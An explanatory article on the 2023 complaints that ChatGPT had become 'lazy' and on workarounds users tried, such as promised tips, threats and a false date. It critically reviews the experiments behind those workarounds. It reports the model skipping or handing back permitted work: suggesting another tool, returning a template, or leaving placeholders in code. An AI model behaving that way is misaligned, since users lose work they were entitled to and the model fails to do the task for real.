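# Prompt workarounds users invented against lazy chatbot answers

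## The complaint about lazy answers and the remedies users tried

In November 2023, users of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched a year earlier, began to call its answers lazy, meaning that they skipped, shortened or handed back work the model could have done. Hoping for fuller answers, users soon began sharing sentences to add to a prompt (the text a user types to the model). These sentences promised the model money, claimed that the user had no hands, or gave a different date. Such workarounds leave the task unchanged, unlike jailbreaks, which try to get content that the model's maker has trained it to withhold.

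### What users reported

The startup founder Matthew Wensing asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for a list of upcoming calendar dates, and it first suggested that he try a different tool. He asked for roughly 50 lines of code and got a few examples, with the advice that he use them as a template and finish the job himself. Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, reported both cases on 1 December, along with Wensing's verdict that GPT had become "more resistant to doing tedious work". Another user, Rohit Krishnan, had posted a crosser list on 28 November, which Digital Trends (2023) reprinted: a file too long to convert, a table that stopped after three lines, a link and a Python file that the model would not read. (The last two may have been a matter of missing access and not of effort.)

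The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported that users most often got incomplete answers when they asked for code. These answers usually contained placeholders, such as the comment "add the remaining cases here", instead of working lines. Programmers had particular cause to complain because, while a thin essay can still be usable, a program with missing lines may not run at all.

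These complaints cover two behaviours that later research named. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of whether models write as much as they are instructed to, distinguishes "direct refusal", where the model declines and produces almost nothing, from "refusal with attempt", where it produces an outline, a summary or a fragment. Wensing's calendar dates are an example of the first, and his template is an example of the second.

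Ethan Mollick, an associate professor at the Wharton School who writes widely about using AI, tried the model himself in November and thought the complaint might be true. CIO Dive quotes him calling his testing "anecdotal"; he added that the system could still do the tasks but prompted users to do the work. Matsakis also distinguished what the model could do from what it did, and noted that rewording the request was sometimes enough. Workarounds were therefore worth trying, because an added sentence might get the model to use a skill it already had, even though it couldn't supply a new one.

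It is much harder to say how common the problem was. The evidence consisted of screenshots and recollections, with no count of lazy answers before and after a given date. Matsakis reported that two OpenAI employees publicly attributed at least some of the trouble to a software bug. Earlier in 2023, some users had wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was getting "dumber" when OpenAI had only adjusted its behaviour.

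### OpenAI's reply

On 8 December 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT account on X acknowledged the feedback "about GPT4 getting lazier". OpenAI (2023) wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix.

Many readers took this to mean that an unchanged model had started to behave differently. OpenAI corrected them in follow-up posts, collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2023), explaining that the model had not "somehow changed itself". It added that differences in behaviour can be subtle, that perhaps only a subset of prompts had got worse, and that customers and staff may need a long time to notice. The version that OpenAI installed on 11 November could therefore have been lazier on some tasks from its first day, with the complaints arriving as people ran into those tasks.

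OpenAI also said that before releasing a model, it runs offline evaluations and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, and then judges whether the new model is an improvement for real users. A model could pass such a check on its average results while doing worse on some tasks, such as those involving long files of code. The company conceded, as quoted by CIO Dive, that training is "not a clean industrial process" and that separate training runs, even on the same data, can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and refusal behaviour.

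Users had their own theories. Krishnan blamed safety training. Others suspected that OpenAI was saving money, since shorter answers cost less to produce. Matsakis cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run, and OpenAI had just halted new subscriptions for lack of capacity. Matsakis found no evidence of a deliberate strategy. In the replies to OpenAI's own post, one user wondered whether a model might be less useful in winter because it imitates people and has access to the date. Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* that by early February 2024, after OpenAI had released a new model, its chief executive Sam Altman was claiming that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy".

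### How an assistant is made

Both the complaint and the remedies make more sense with some idea of how a chatbot comes about. Developers build it in two stages.

The first is pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of human writing through a program that only predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting program can continue almost any text, but it is not yet an assistant. It may well follow a question with another question, because exam papers list questions one after another.

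Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, human or automated ratings, and rewards. One part, preference optimization, makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers raters prefer. A rater might pick the better of two answers to the same request, and training uses many such choices.

Models could have picked up laziness at either stage. Human writing contains plenty of half-finished work, and a model that learned from it can reproduce that. Raters may have marked down long-winded answers. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, hypothesize that raters taught models that shorter is better, even when a user has asked for length. Their experiments cannot confirm this because they measured answers, not training.

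### The remedies

The rationale for most of the workarounds comes from pretraining. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and chief technology officer of the software company Databricks, told CIO Dive that the web holds writing about physics by both professors and schoolchildren, and that assigning the model the role of an expert is a way of asking it to match the professors' text. By the same logic, adding a sentence like those that precede careful work in human writing should make the model more likely to produce careful work. The table gives a typical wording of each type.

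| Type | Typical wording | Supposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | "I'll tip you $20 if you do this well." | People put more into work that someone pays for |
| Penalty | "You will lose marks for every part you leave out." | People check their work when an omission costs them something |
| Disability | "I don't have fingers." | A template is useless to someone who cannot fill it in |
| High stakes | "My job depends on this." | People answer a serious plea with more care |
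| Encouragement | "Take a breath. You are wonderful at this." | Calm and praise go with patient, thorough work |
| Changed date | "It is May." | People get less done in December, before the holidays |

Researchers use the term emotional stimulus for an added sentence that expresses feeling, stakes or encouragement. The fourth and fifth rows fit this definition most clearly. Unlike the other remedies, the changed date contains no appeal, only a statement that is usually false.

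Claiming a disability gives the chatbot a practical reason to answer in full as well as an emotional one, which makes the early reports of success hard to interpret. One user replied to OpenAI's December post that he had fixed the problem by writing, "I don't have fingers, write the entire thing i'm asking for". The second half of that sentence is an instruction to leave nothing out, and if the answers did improve, that instruction alone could have been the cause. Press coverage did not mention such doubts. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, a news summary of 12 December, stated that ChatGPT "definitely works better" when a user tells it to take a breath or claims to have no hands, and gave no measurement for either.

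Users also combined remedies. Mollick gave the best-known example in an April 2024 *New York Times* interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, excerpted in New Savanna's *The seasonal oddities of AI* (2024): "I will pay you $20, you are wonderful at this. It is summer." He added a favourite colour for the model and a claim that Sam Altman loves it. He meant this mix of reward, encouragement and a changed date as a caricature. Earlier in the interview, he had said that telling the model a job is at stake and offering it a tip of $20 or $100 do seem to help, and that he had once shown it pictures of fine weather before asking it to get to work. But he advised people to stop worrying about such "magic spells" and talk to the model normally. When a combination works, the user also can't tell which part was responsible, or whether one part would have been enough.

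Mollick also mentioned in passing that even the number of spaces in a prompt can change the answer. This is prompt sensitivity, the tendency of answers to change when wording changes in ways that should not matter. A promised tip might therefore change an answer simply by adding words, whatever the words mean. To test whether the meaning matters, an experimenter would have to compare the tip with a neutral sentence of about the same length.

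### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The same prompt, sent twice, often produces two different answers. The model scores every possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token, a step that *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The temperature setting controls how much the answers vary. The software divides each score by the temperature before converting it, so a higher temperature narrows the gap between likely and unlikely tokens.

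In an invented example, a model has written five items of an eight-item list and can continue in only two ways. It can start a sixth item, which has a score of 2, or start a closing sentence, which has a score of 1. Each probability is proportional to *e* raised to the score divided by the temperature. At temperature 1, the model continues the list in 73% of runs and stops in 27%. It continues in 88% of runs at temperature 0.5 and 66% at 1.5. Most users would therefore find the model diligent, but a sizeable minority using the same model and prompt would find it lazy.

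Real models' answers to the same prompt vary a good deal. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 programming problems from three collections to ChatGPT five times at the default temperature of 1 and ran the resulting programs on test cases. In the collection where the programs agreed most, 47.56% of the problems had no test on which all five gave the same output; in the one where they agreed least, the figure was 75.76%. For 39.63% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used set, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none.

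Setting the temperature to 0, which should make the software always take the top-scoring token, reduces the variation but doesn't end it. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each at that setting on eight multiple-choice tasks. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst run. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the college mathematics questions. The researchers suspect the cause is shortcuts that providers use to serve many customers at once, since a small model run on their own machines without those shortcuts gave repeatable results. Agreement between runs also fell as answers grew longer. If that holds outside multiple-choice questions, the variation is worst for long pieces of work, which drew the complaints about laziness.

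Chatbot answers vary from run to run, so the typical testimonial is weak evidence. A user gets a lazy answer, adds a sentence about a tip, gets a full answer and posts the discovery. But people try a workaround only after a bad answer, and the next answer may well be better without any help. If a prompt yields a full answer in 60% of runs, a sentence that has no effect, tried after each failure, will appear to work 60% of the time. Ma and Liu mention that users often get a better draft just by asking ChatGPT to try again. A fair test has to run the prompt many times with the sentence and many times without it, and compare the two sets.

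### Length, completeness and correctness

It also has to define what counts as a better answer. A workaround might change an answer's length (in words, tokens or characters), its completeness (how much of the requested work it contains) or its correctness. Users who complained of laziness wanted completeness most. Length is far easier to measure, but an answer can get longer without becoming more complete or more correct.

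Suppose someone asks for the capitals of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark, and the model replies: "Norway: Oslo. Sweden: Stockholm. Continue the same way for the others." The user asks again, promising a tip, and the model replies: "Happy to help with this one. The capital of Norway is the city of Oslo, and the capital of Sweden is the city of Stockholm. You can complete the list yourself by continuing in the same way for each of the other countries." The answer has grown from 11 words to 43 but still gives only the two capitals that the first answer had already given correctly.

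In Ma and Liu's experiment, two measures of completeness disagreed about the same answer. The researchers asked GPT-4o for eight challenges in aligning AI with human values and got five, yet the answer scored 0.90 out of 1 for coverage, based on expected keywords. They then repeated the request after adding an instruction to be as exhaustive as possible to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. The answer shrank from 299 words to 269. On a request for a 1,000-word essay, the same addition increased the length from 326 words to 988.

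The experiment covered only a handful of prompts, and the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7 when they added the instruction, so the jump to 988 words cannot be attributed to the instruction alone. Their results table also gives coverage only for the answers written without the instruction, so although the essay tripled in length, readers can't tell how much more of the subject it covered.

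## Offering the model a tip

Promising the model a tip began as a joke on 28 November 2023, when Theia Vogel, a programmer who posts on X as thebes, made fun of the idea of tipping ChatGPT. A reader asked whether a tip might actually help, and on 1 December Vogel said she had tried it and it worked. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* reprinted her posts, and researchers who later tested tips followed her example.

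### Longer answers to one request

According to Superhuman's *What happens when you give ChatGPT money*, Vogel's base prompt was "Can you show me the code for a simple convnet using PyTorch?" (A convnet is a neural network often used on images, and PyTorch is a library for programming one.) She sent the prompt unchanged and in three other versions, which added that she would not tip, would tip $20 for a perfect solution, or would tip $200. She averaged the length of five answers to each version. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reports that, compared with answers to the unchanged prompt, answers were 2% shorter when she said she would not tip, 6% longer when she offered $20 and 11% longer when she offered $200.

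Vogel attributed the extra length to more detail in the answers. The model never mentioned the tip until she brought it up, and then it declined the money. The newsletter Superhuman repeated the test and also got longer answers when it offered larger tips. Windows Central claimed in its headline that tips made answers more accurate as well, but Vogel had measured only length.

Five answers per condition can't support much, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary in length anyway. The press reports give no measure of this variation. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that the lengths have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of one answer from the average) of 15% of the average. An average of five answers is steadier than a single answer, but a comparison of two averages combines the errors of both. The standard error of the difference is

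15% × √(2/5) ≈ 9.5%.

Vogel's largest gap, 11%, is therefore 1.16 standard errors wide, less than the 1.96 or so that researchers usually require before they call a difference statistically significant. If tips had no effect, two averages of five answers would differ by 11% or more, in either direction, in about a quarter of comparisons.

A larger sample would help. Experimenters often aim for 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real effect of the expected size in 80% of repetitions. The number of answers needed in each condition is then

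2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/11)² ≈ 29.

Here 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the power to 80%. Detecting smaller effects takes far more answers, about 98 per condition for the 6% that Vogel found with a $20 tip. With five answers per condition, a test would detect a true effect of 11% only about one time in five.

The order of the four averages is some evidence for her result. They rose from the refused tip up to $200, as one would expect if money mattered, and chance produces any given order of four only once in 24 times. But readers would probably have been just as impressed if $20 had beaten $200, and chance puts both tips above both of the other conditions one time in six.

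Collecting more answers to the same request wouldn't show whether tips work on other requests or make answers more complete. A test of the coding tool aider included a tip in a longer appeal meant to prevent unfinished code, so the tip's effect can't be separated from that of the rest of the appeal.

### An exact length and 100 combinations

Max Woolf, a data scientist who had used promised tips in his own prompts and strongly suspected they worked, ran a much larger test in February 2024. He didn't trust length as a measure, because a longer answer may just ramble, so he asked for stories of an exact length and measured how far off they were.

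Woolf used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model than GPT-4, and asked for stories involving AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball. Without a length limit, 100 stories averaged 1,834 characters. Woolf then added an instruction to the system prompt that each story must be exactly 200 characters long and generated another 100. This is difficult because the model writes in tokens, which contain varying numbers of characters. The stories shrank to roughly 200 characters, but some were much longer.

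He scored each set by its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between each story's length and the 200-character target. A 250-character story has a squared error of 2,500 and a 300-character story has one of 10,000, so a miss twice as large counts four times as much.

Woolf then promised the model a reward for following all the constraints, again with 100 stories for each wording. A $500 tip and a $100,000 bonus both lowered the error. With a $1,000 tip, more of the stories fell close to 200 characters, but a few very long ones pushed up the average. Larger sums didn't bring steadily better results, although they had seemed to in Vogel's test. Of the six other rewards Woolf tried, world peace worked best, and making the model's mother proud had little effect. He also tried nine threats, including fines, dismissal and death, and threatening a $1,000 fine worked better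 than any reward.

To check whether these sentences had changed the stories' lengths, he used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At each length, the test compares the share of stories in each set that are that long or shorter, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same source. With 100 stories in each set, the gap must be at least about 20 percentage points for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. For example, if half of the plain stories had at most 210 characters, a 20-point gap at that length would mean that either 70% or 30% of the tipped stories did.

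Most of Woolf's p-values were high, but this doesn't show that the rewards had no effect, because the test could easily miss an effect on 10% of the stories. The test is also barely affected by how far the longest stories overshoot the target length, while a few such stories can account for most of the squared error. That may be why some prompts had much lower errors than the plain prompt but unremarkable p-values.

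Woolf next combined rewards with threats. He paired each of nine rewards, or no reward, with each of nine threats, or no threat, for a total of 100 combinations. He generated 30 stories for each and looked for the combination with the lowest error.

The winner of such a contest will look good even if no sentence has any effect. Suppose that 29 of a combination's 30 stories miss the target length by 30 characters each and the last one runs to 600 characters. The mean squared error is then about 6,200, but it would be 900 without the long story. If every story has a 5% chance of running this long, whatever the prompt, the probability that a set of 30 contains no such story is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Around 21 of the 100 combinations would then have a far lower error than the rest through luck alone, and the winner would be one of them.

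The same thing happens when scores follow a bell curve. The best of 100 equally good prompts will score, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. That would count as a statistically significant result for a single prompt chosen in advance. Users who share workarounds unknowingly make a similar selection, because many people try many sentences and mostly post the successes.

Testing the winners again on new answers removes this advantage, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second. Woolf did this with his best six combinations, generating 200 stories for each. Their average lengths were much closer to 200 characters, and their errors were low. This is his experiment's best evidence that incentives work, although all six sets contained some very long stories. The overall winner combined a promise that the model would meet its true love with a threat that all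 its friends would abandon it.

Even a successful retest can't show that the reward caused the effect. Woolf did not compare the promises and threats with neutral sentences of similar length. His test also had little to do with laziness, since the model had to write less than it normally would and stop at the right place.

### Judging quality

For his second test, Woolf asked GPT-4 for a two-paragraph newspaper article about kittens that use language models to learn beach volleyball. He set the temperature to 0 and generated one article for each of the 100 combinations. GPT-4 also rated the articles. Woolf told it to act as editor-in-chief of the *New York Times* and answer "Yes" if the text was good writing that needed no edits and "No" if not. He restricted its output to these two tokens and used the probability of "Yes", multiplied by 100, as the score.

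Woolf found no reward or threat that tended to raise scores regardless of what it was paired with. The ten articles written with a $500 tip, for example, did not tend to score above the others. The best article, with a score of 95, came from a prompt that promised the model that its mother would be proud and threatened to fire it, though neither incentive had done well in the first test. One of the other top scores came from the prompt with no reward or threat.

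Woolf called the overall result inconclusive. He still suspected an effect but thought finding it would take new experiments and larger samples. Because each combination had only one article, a high score could reflect the incentive, chance wording or a quirk of the rater.

Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023) had already published a much more favourable verdict on tipping in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4*. They recommend 26 "principles" for writing prompts, and the sixth is to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!" For each principle, they chose 20 questions, put them to seven models with and without it, collected one answer per prompt, and had people compare the two versions. Search Engine Journal read one of their charts as showing a 45% improvement from tipping.

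That figure probably counts questions, since Bsharat and colleagues say another principle improved results on every question they applied it to. With 20 questions, 45% would mean nine better answers, which is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 66%.

Bsharat and colleagues describe no test in which the same prompt was run twice without a tip, and this is a bigger problem than the small sample. If raters always had to name a winner, the second answer would be judged an improvement half of the time, so the share of improved answers means little without this comparison. The researchers also don't mention hiding from raters which answer came from the recommended prompt, so a rater who expected the principle to work could have favoured its answers.

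Practically every principle passed, which also counts against the method. The paper gives an average improvement of about 50% across models, so tipping, at 45%, would be a slightly below-average principle. The 26 principles didn't include a meaningless sentence that should have failed. Some revised prompts also asked for something different from the originals. One on climate change added a request for differing viewpoints, and an arithmetic problem came with a hint. The tip sentence doesn't change the task, but in the paper's opening example it appears together with a request for a simple explanation. Bsharat and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited selection of questions and that other raters might judge differently.

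### Accuracy and the effect of a single space

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, used 11 tasks with known answers, so their results depended less on raters' opinions. The tasks included deciding whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet is sarcastic and which of four answers fits a passage. They tested GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's open model, with 7 billion (7B) to 70 billion (70B) adjustable values, all at temperature 0. Inspired by Vogel's post, they tried sentences promising a tip of between $1 and $1,000 "for a perfect response", and another saying there would be no tip. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all the tasks.

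| Sentence about a tip | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| No tip | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $100 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Tips made almost no difference to GPT-3.5, which did marginally worse with any sentence about tipping than with none. The smallest Llama model improved by almost 11 points when Salinas and Morstatter promised it $10. The largest got worse with every tip and lost 8 points at $1,000. Each figure is based on about 11,000 answers, so differences of this size are not sampling noise. All three Llama models did worse at $1,000 than at $1, although larger tips should have helped more if payment increased effort.

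The gain in the smallest model may not come from the reward either, because that model is also sensitive to changes in wording. When Salinas and Morstatter turned the question into an instruction, for instance by replacing "Which label is best?" with "Select the best label," the model's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 49.4% without any promise of a tip.

They found more evidence for this when they compared which questions models got right and wrong with each version of the prompt. For GPT-3.5, the versions that promised a tip and the one that refused it produced similar patterns of right and wrong answers. Mentioning a tip at all seems to have mattered more than whether the model would receive it. But the larger the promised tip, the more the pattern differed from the one produced by the refusal.

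Even adding one space to the beginning or end of the prompt, which doesn't alter its meaning, changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's 11,000 answers, or about 5%. (The Llama software removes such spaces before the model receives the prompt.) GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, or roughly 10 to 20 answers, because wrong answers became right about as often as right ones became wrong.

This is prompt sensitivity, and it can mislead anyone who tests a workaround on only a few questions. Someone who adds a tip and sees a wrong answer become right has observed a real change, but adding a space might have done the same, and either addition might have made a correct answer wrong on another question. Some of the 500 changes may not be due to the space, since a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. Separating the two causes would require running the unchanged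 prompt repeatedly.

Salinas and Morstatter compared their results with those of Bsharat and colleagues and found that tipping had a much smaller effect, except in the smallest Llama model. The two findings can both be right, because people may prefer an answer that is no more accurate. But a classification task is a poor test of the original complaint about lazy answers, because a model that only has to answer "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic" can't cut a list short or replace code with a placeholder.

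### Tips and newer models

By 2026, economists had a practical reason to ask whether models respond to money. Some of their experiments pay people for tedious work such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table, and online participants can hand the job to a chatbot. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between February 2025 and March 2026, on eight such tasks. One version of the prompt promised "a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer", and another stated that there would be no payment. Each model attempted each task 20 times with each version, for 3,680 answers per version.

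The models got 68.6% of the answers right with the bonus and 68.1% without. A neutral prompt that didn't mention payment gave 68.5%. When Belotti and colleagues told the models that they were human participants in an experiment, the figure was 68.6% with and without the bonus. Treating all the answers as independent gives the half-point difference a margin of error of about plus or minus two points, so a substantial average effect is unlikely. For individual models on individual tasks, most differences were no more than two answers out of 20, and scores rose on some tasks and fell on others. The paper's tables print several p-values above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so the averages are more reliable evidence.

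The tasks left limited room for a tip to help. Without any mention of money, the models solved every addition problem and at least 90% of the problems in three other tasks. They solved only a quarter of the sudokus, but difficulty in reading the grid may have held them back more than lack of effort. Belotti and colleagues also ran the models that adapt their reasoning at high effort, a documented setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. They capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning. A promised bonus might have more effect on a model that is free to work longer, or on an answer that can be more or less complete.

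Belotti and colleagues go too far when they explain their result by arguing that every query sets off a fixed computation, whatever the prompt's wording, so models have no effort to adjust. Even if the computation for each token is fixed, the number of tokens can vary, and a model that stops after five items of an eight-item list has done less work than one that finishes it.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) also tested open-ended work. They assembled 1,305 small assignments, from explaining code to counting to a billion, and gave them to five somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They added the sentence "Successfully completing this task will earn you a $1000 reward." before some of the requests. They asked the models to rate their motivation from 0 to 100, and had a language model grade the answers for qualities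 such as completion, effort and attention to detail.

The promise raised the models' self-reported motivation. When Nahum and colleagues offered a choice between two tasks, it also made a model more likely to choose the one that carried the reward. But neither money nor the other encouraging sentences reliably improved the work. Some combinations of model and sentence led to more effort or slightly better answers, and others did not. Telling the models that a task was meaningless had a more consistent effect, making their answers shorter and worse.

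Models tended to produce better answers on the tasks for which they reported more motivation. The correlation with overall performance was between 0.33 and 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This may be because some tasks, such as explaining code, are both easier for a model to do well and more likely to get a high motivation rating. If so, promising $1,000 can raise the rating without making the task easier, and the answers may not improve.

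A direct request to do well seems more effective. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested one on seven models, using a competition in which good work would win funding for a healthcare programme at a children's hospital. Every prompt offered the same prize, but half also included a passage stressing how important the competition was and that the model had to perform well. Answers written with this passage won 76.8% of paired comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The improvement met the researchers' criterion in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

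The added passage combined an instruction with an appeal to high stakes, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. It does show that these models could do better work than they did when the prompt offered only the prize. The gain was largest for essays, where answers with the passage won 84.0% of comparisons. It was smallest for translations, at 61.8%, perhaps because the original text determines most of what a translation must contain.

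## Telling the model that it is May

OpenAI gives ChatGPT the current date ahead of the user's first message. According to the winter-break hypothesis, this date made the model lazy in late 2023. People do less in December and put work off until the new year, so a model trained on their writing might also do less when given a December date. If so, telling the model that it is May should bring back fuller answers.

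The user who raised the idea in reply to OpenAI's post of 8 December also offered a more ordinary explanation, that people find it hard to judge how well such a complex system is performing. Within days, a developer named Rob Lynch tested the idea.

### Lynch's 954 answers

Lynch asked GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, to write code for a machine-learning task without using libraries, the ready-made code that programmers normally use for such work. He sent the request through the API, which lets developers write their own system prompt. In one version of the system prompt he told the model that it was May, and in the other that it was December.

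The programmer Simon Willison copied Lynch's results to his blog. Lynch collected 477 answers for each month, averaging 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. He compared the lengths with a t-test, which measures the gap between two averages in standard errors, and got a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the date had no effect, a gap this large would occur less than once in four million such tests.

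Lynch's post gave no figure for how much the answers varied, but one can work it out from the p-value. With samples of this size, 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a gap of about 5.2 standard errors. The gap was 212 characters, so one standard error is about 41 characters, and the standard deviation of the lengths is

41 ÷ √(2/477) ≈ 630 characters.

That is 15% of the average length, the same spread as in the calculation about Vogel's tips. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the standardized effect:

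212 ÷ 630 ≈ 0.34.

The effect is modest: the average December answer was 4.9% shorter than the average May answer, or perhaps five or six lines of code. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap is probably between about 130 and 290 characters. If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a random May answer will be longer than a random December answer about 59% of the time.

TechRadar's *AI might take a 'winter break'* described the model as about 5% less productive in the holiday season, but Lynch had measured only the length of its answers. He would have needed to check for placeholders and missing functions to tell whether the answers were lazy or just brief.

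### Arawjo's objection and the rerun

Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that Lynch's test was invalid because the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Van der Watt reported in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023) that Arawjo ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference between the months.

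The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a t-test requires the averages to be roughly normal, not the individual lengths. According to slides on experimental design published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, it is reasonable to assume the averages are roughly normal when the samples are large enough. The average of many independent values tends to follow a bell curve even when the values themselves don't. Skew also largely cancels out in a comparison like Lynch's, because very long answers pull up both averages.

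*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, warns against relying on the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points, because the results will usually look more certain than they are. Lynch's samples are larger than that, but not by much. His exact p-value may be unreliable, but the true value would have to be more than 200,000 times larger to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

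The failed rerun is potentially more serious, but how much it matters depends on its sample size, which van der Watt doesn't give. *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a second-hand summary by Ximalaya Technology Team, engineers at a Chinese audio company, describes a rerun with 80 answers per month and a p-value of about 0.089. The engineers don't say who ran it, but that person used ChainForge, Arawjo's program for comparing prompts, so it was probably Arawjo. They call the test a t-test, which doesn't fit van der Watt's account.

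Suppose that the date really does shorten answers by 212 characters and that the lengths vary as much as Lynch's did. With 80 answers per month, the standard error of the gap is

630 × √(2/80) ≈ 100 characters.

In samples this small, a gap must reach about 1.98 standard errors, or just under 200 characters, to be significant. If the true gap is 212 characters, as Lynch estimated, Arawjo's rerun had only about a 56% chance of detecting it. That chance falls to about 25% if the true gap is nearer 130 characters and rises to about 83% if it is nearer 290. For an 80% chance of detecting a 212-character gap, Arawjo would have needed about 136 answers for each month.

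A rerun of this size will therefore fail 44% of the time if Lynch's effect is real and 95% of the time if there is no effect. A failure alone is a reason for more doubt but far from a refutation. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability that the effect is real from 50% to about 32%.

The p-value of 0.089 corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard errors, or roughly 170 characters, but the Ximalaya engineers don't say which month had the shorter answers. If it was December, the gap is nearly the same as Lynch's, and the result is about four times as likely if his effect is real as if there is no effect. If it was May, the result is several hundred times less likely if his effect is real than if there is none. The published accounts therefore don't show whether the "failed" replication mildly supports Lynch or is strong evidence against him.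 TechRadar also mentions one successful reproduction but gives no numbers.

Neither Lynch's p-value nor Arawjo's allows for the possibility that the model changed during the test. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports the results of questioning Anthropic's model Sonnet 5 every day. On most days the model gave January 2026 as its training cutoff, and its comments averaged 71.0 characters. On six days it gave August 2026, and its comments averaged 82.5 characters. The researchers suspect that users were getting a different model or configuration under the same name.

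That 16% difference is more than three times Lynch's. A tester who collected all the May answers first and the December answers afterwards could mistake such a switch for an effect of the date. Alternating between the two prompts would prevent this, but Lynch doesn't say in his post what order he used.

### Whether December is special

Even if the date did shorten the answers, it may not be because December suggests holidays. Lynch compared only May and December, and models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so replacing May with June might also have changed the average length. Later researchers have tried many more dates, though on other models and mostly with other measures.

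In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) put every date of 2024 into the system prompts of nine open models and asked them questions whose answers don't depend on the date. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice tests, 7 on programming problems and 14 on mathematics. With so many dates, luck alone would make the best and worst look very different, a problem that also applies to the best of Woolf's 100 combinations.

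The researchers found no pattern in the multiple-choice results. Across 27 combinations of model and test, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. A slump confined to December might escape that measure, but they also checked how often two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on the same date. They matched on 51% of dates, compared with 50% expected by chance. If every model had been below its average throughout December and the other months had been random, the figure would have been about 54%.

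These results are evidence against a winter slump in accuracy common to all models. But multiple-choice questions, like Salinas and Morstatter's classification tasks, are a poor test of laziness. A slump in the programming results would be closer to what users complained about, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report looking for the same patterns there.

They also tested GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, on each day from 3 to 9 December 2025. Its scores on one set of questions varied by up to 4%, although two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. The season doesn't change within that week, so a date can affect a model's answers without suggesting more or less work. For one of the open models, accuracy varied as much across six wordings of the system prompt as it did across the dates.

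In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six open models nine dates between 2024 and 2026 and compared their answers to the same questions, including programming problems. Switching from one date to another changed an answer's word count by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model.

This doesn't show that Lynch's 4.9% is an underestimate, because the two figures measure different things. Zahran and colleagues ignored the direction of each change. If one answer grows by 20% and another of the same length shrinks by 20%, the average change is 20%, but the average length stays the same. Their figures show how easily a date changes an answer, but not whether December makes answers shorter.

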